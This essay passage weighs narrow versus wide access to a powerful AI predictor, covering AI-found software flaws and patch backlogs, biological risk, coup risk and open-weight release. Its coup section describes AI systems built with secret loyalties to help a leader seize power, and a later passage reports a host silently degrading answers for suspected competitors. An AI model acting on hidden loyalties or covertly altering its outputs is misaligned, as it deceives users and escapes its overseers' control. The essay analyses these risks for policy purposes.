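Software has a good precedent for sharing powerful tools. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws faster than any human, and anyone can download them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that fuzzers became a standard defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer finds the crash but doesn't help plan the rest of an attack.

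Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders its Mythos Preview model, provides more recent evidence. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find in Firefox 148, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. But open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them when the programme's first results came out. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

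By November 2026 the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed. In about two months the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These figures make the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard and found that Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had published fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Fixes that companies such as Microsoft make to their own software don't appear in the ledger. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had time to report.

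The quality of the reports matters too. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that checks each flaw before reporting it, and says that projects have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings.

Giving more operators a predictor could therefore add to the backlog faster than people clear it. A predictor that also helped people check and repair flaws would be more useful. Techzine reports that customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

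So far the backlog doesn't seem to have helped attackers much. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But thousands of findings are still private, and attackers have only recently been able to download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable result assumes that organisations invest in defence. A school with no security staff gains little from access to an excellent predictor, while someone attacking the school may gain a lot.

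Not every defender needs their own access, either. When one team repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits. A thousand well-chosen defenders might therefore provide much of the protection that a million operators would. The main exceptions are systems only their owners can inspect, such as a hospital's private network, but a security company could use the predictor on the owner's behalf.

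### Biology is harder to repair

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Swire's argument that openness helps software because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publishing them prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, doesn't publish the location of its landmines, because outsiders have little to teach it.

A software company can write a patch in days and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Publishing a weakness in the human immune system wouldn't let anyone fix it the same way. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise the first widely used vaccines until that December, and health workers then had to vaccinate people one at a time.

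A better predictor may not close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biological attackers currently have the advantage over defenders, and that AI could increase it. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result is not a forecast for biology.

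Biology probably has a larger share of attacks that nobody can stop in time. If that share is one in five instead of one in 20, the table's risk with a million operators rises from 0.05 to 0.18.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments can block a biological attack at later steps, for example by screening DNA orders. Such controls lower p, but governments can impose them however many operators the predictor has. They therefore make wide access less dangerous but are not a reason to prefer it.

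### A few powerful operators

Limiting the predictor to a few operators doesn't make it safe if those few are dangerous. If five operators each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. If 10,000 operators each have a one-in-a-million chance, the total risk is about 1 percent.

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues explain why having only a few operators might be dangerous. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to run the government, and those people can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. They warn about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the capabilities most useful in a coup.

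If LawZero's training works, a non-agentic predictor should have no secret loyalties, provided nobody has tampered with its training data or starting assumptions. The design doesn't prevent exclusive access, though, and a predictor won't refuse to help plan a coup, though an agent with values of its own might. If a president who controls the scaffold asks which generals would probably support dissolving parliament, the predictor estimates a probability for each. The president would still need people, or agents built on the predictor, to carry out the plan.

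Wider access could help by giving the same advice to the president's opponents. A parliament or a court could ask the predictor how likely it is that a series of unusual orders is the start of a coup. But the original five operators would still have the predictor, so comparing five dangerous operators with 10,000 ordinary ones is misleading. Adding operators reduces the total risk only if it makes the original five less dangerous.

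Suppose giving the predictor to others cuts each powerful operator's p from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and that each newcomer adds a probability of one in a million.

| Newcomers | Risk if the five are unaffected | Risk if the five become less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 | — |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With 10,000 newcomers, wider access cuts the risk by almost two thirds, but with about 76,000 the benefit disappears. The case for wider access is therefore strongest when it adds a limited number of independent institutions that could stop a coup, such as legislatures, courts, newspapers and rival laboratories. A few hundred of them might achieve most of the reduction, and a million more operators would mainly add risk.

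Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, goes much further. In a Wall Street Journal article, he defended wide access to advanced AI, calling a balance of power the foundation of safety. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied that strategists struggled to keep nuclear deterrence stable with two main players, so a stable balance among 8.3 billion people is far from assured. He also noted that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats, where a balance of power would presumably not be enough.

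Wroe prefers regulation by accountable, elected governments to either open access for everyone or control by a few companies. His answer works less well where the government itself is the danger, one of the cases that worry Davidson and colleagues.

### What restriction costs

Restricting a predictor also keeps it from people who would use it well. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and each operator's chance of causing it, p, is one in a million over ten years. As long as the total risk is low, each extra operator adds about $1 million in expected damage, which the benefits of their access would need to exceed. A laboratory's new antibiotic could easily be worth more than that. Help with a tax return probably isn't, and a hosted version that blocks dangerous questions could provide it. The calculation breaks down for human extinction, because no sum of money would compensate anyone.

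Advocates of open-weight models argue that hosted access is a poor substitute for downloadable models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everybody depends on a few companies for an essential technology. People who can download a model can check it for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and use it without sending private data to its developer. By August 2025 developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The essay accepts restrictions only where there is good evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

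That standard is hard to meet in time, since years without a disaster are weak evidence about p, and the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the main approach to catastrophic risks should be resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their later essay they describe restriction as brittle because everything depends on one barrier. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, or somebody finds a much cheaper way to train them, the barrier fails suddenly and society is unprepared.

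Delay helps little unless people use it to lower p, so the work done before the barrier fails can matter more than exactly when it fails. But a country can restrict the predictor and prepare at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also admit that the transition will be rough, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little to improve resilience. If governments keep neglecting resilience, wide access would increase N without lowering p.

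Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. The restrictions delayed those benefits but were reversible.

Releasing a model's parameters can't be reversed in the same way, as the AI Frontiers essay concedes. Suppose a predictor has 100,000 operators and p turns out to be one in 100,000 per decade, ten times what the developer expected. A host that notices serious attempts after a year can close the service, having run about a 10 percent risk of disaster. If the developer has published the parameters, people keep their copies, and the risk over the decade is 63 percent. Starting with hosted access gives up some benefits, but the developer can still publish the parameters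 later or close the service. This reply is weaker if a rival has already published an equally good predictor.

### Who profits from each answer

The companies in this debate stand to gain from the policies they recommend. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licences and export controls on the most advanced models. Companies that keep their models on their own computers can meet such rules more easily than companies that publish them, so the rules would also hold back competitors. Anthropic's warnings about dangerous cyber capabilities also help advertise its security products.

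Meta once promoted open-weight models as a way to avoid depending on another company's AI. By August 2025 it had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed, citing safety. AI Frontiers notes that the companies most able to give away expensive models are those with another large source of income. These companies can stop giving models away when it no longer suits them.

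A host's commercial interests can also affect the answers it gives. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed it after criticism. The same practice would be especially damaging in a predictor, because users could not easily tell that a probability had been altered. Outside auditors could detect such changes by comparing the host's answers with the model's original estimates, and the host would not have to publish the parameters.

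Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists from many institutions could work on the most advanced models without joining a private company. Such a commons would add independent experts who could find a predictor's faults and question the companies' claims about safety. It would still have to decide whom to admit and which results to publish, and one careless member could release something the others wanted to withhold.
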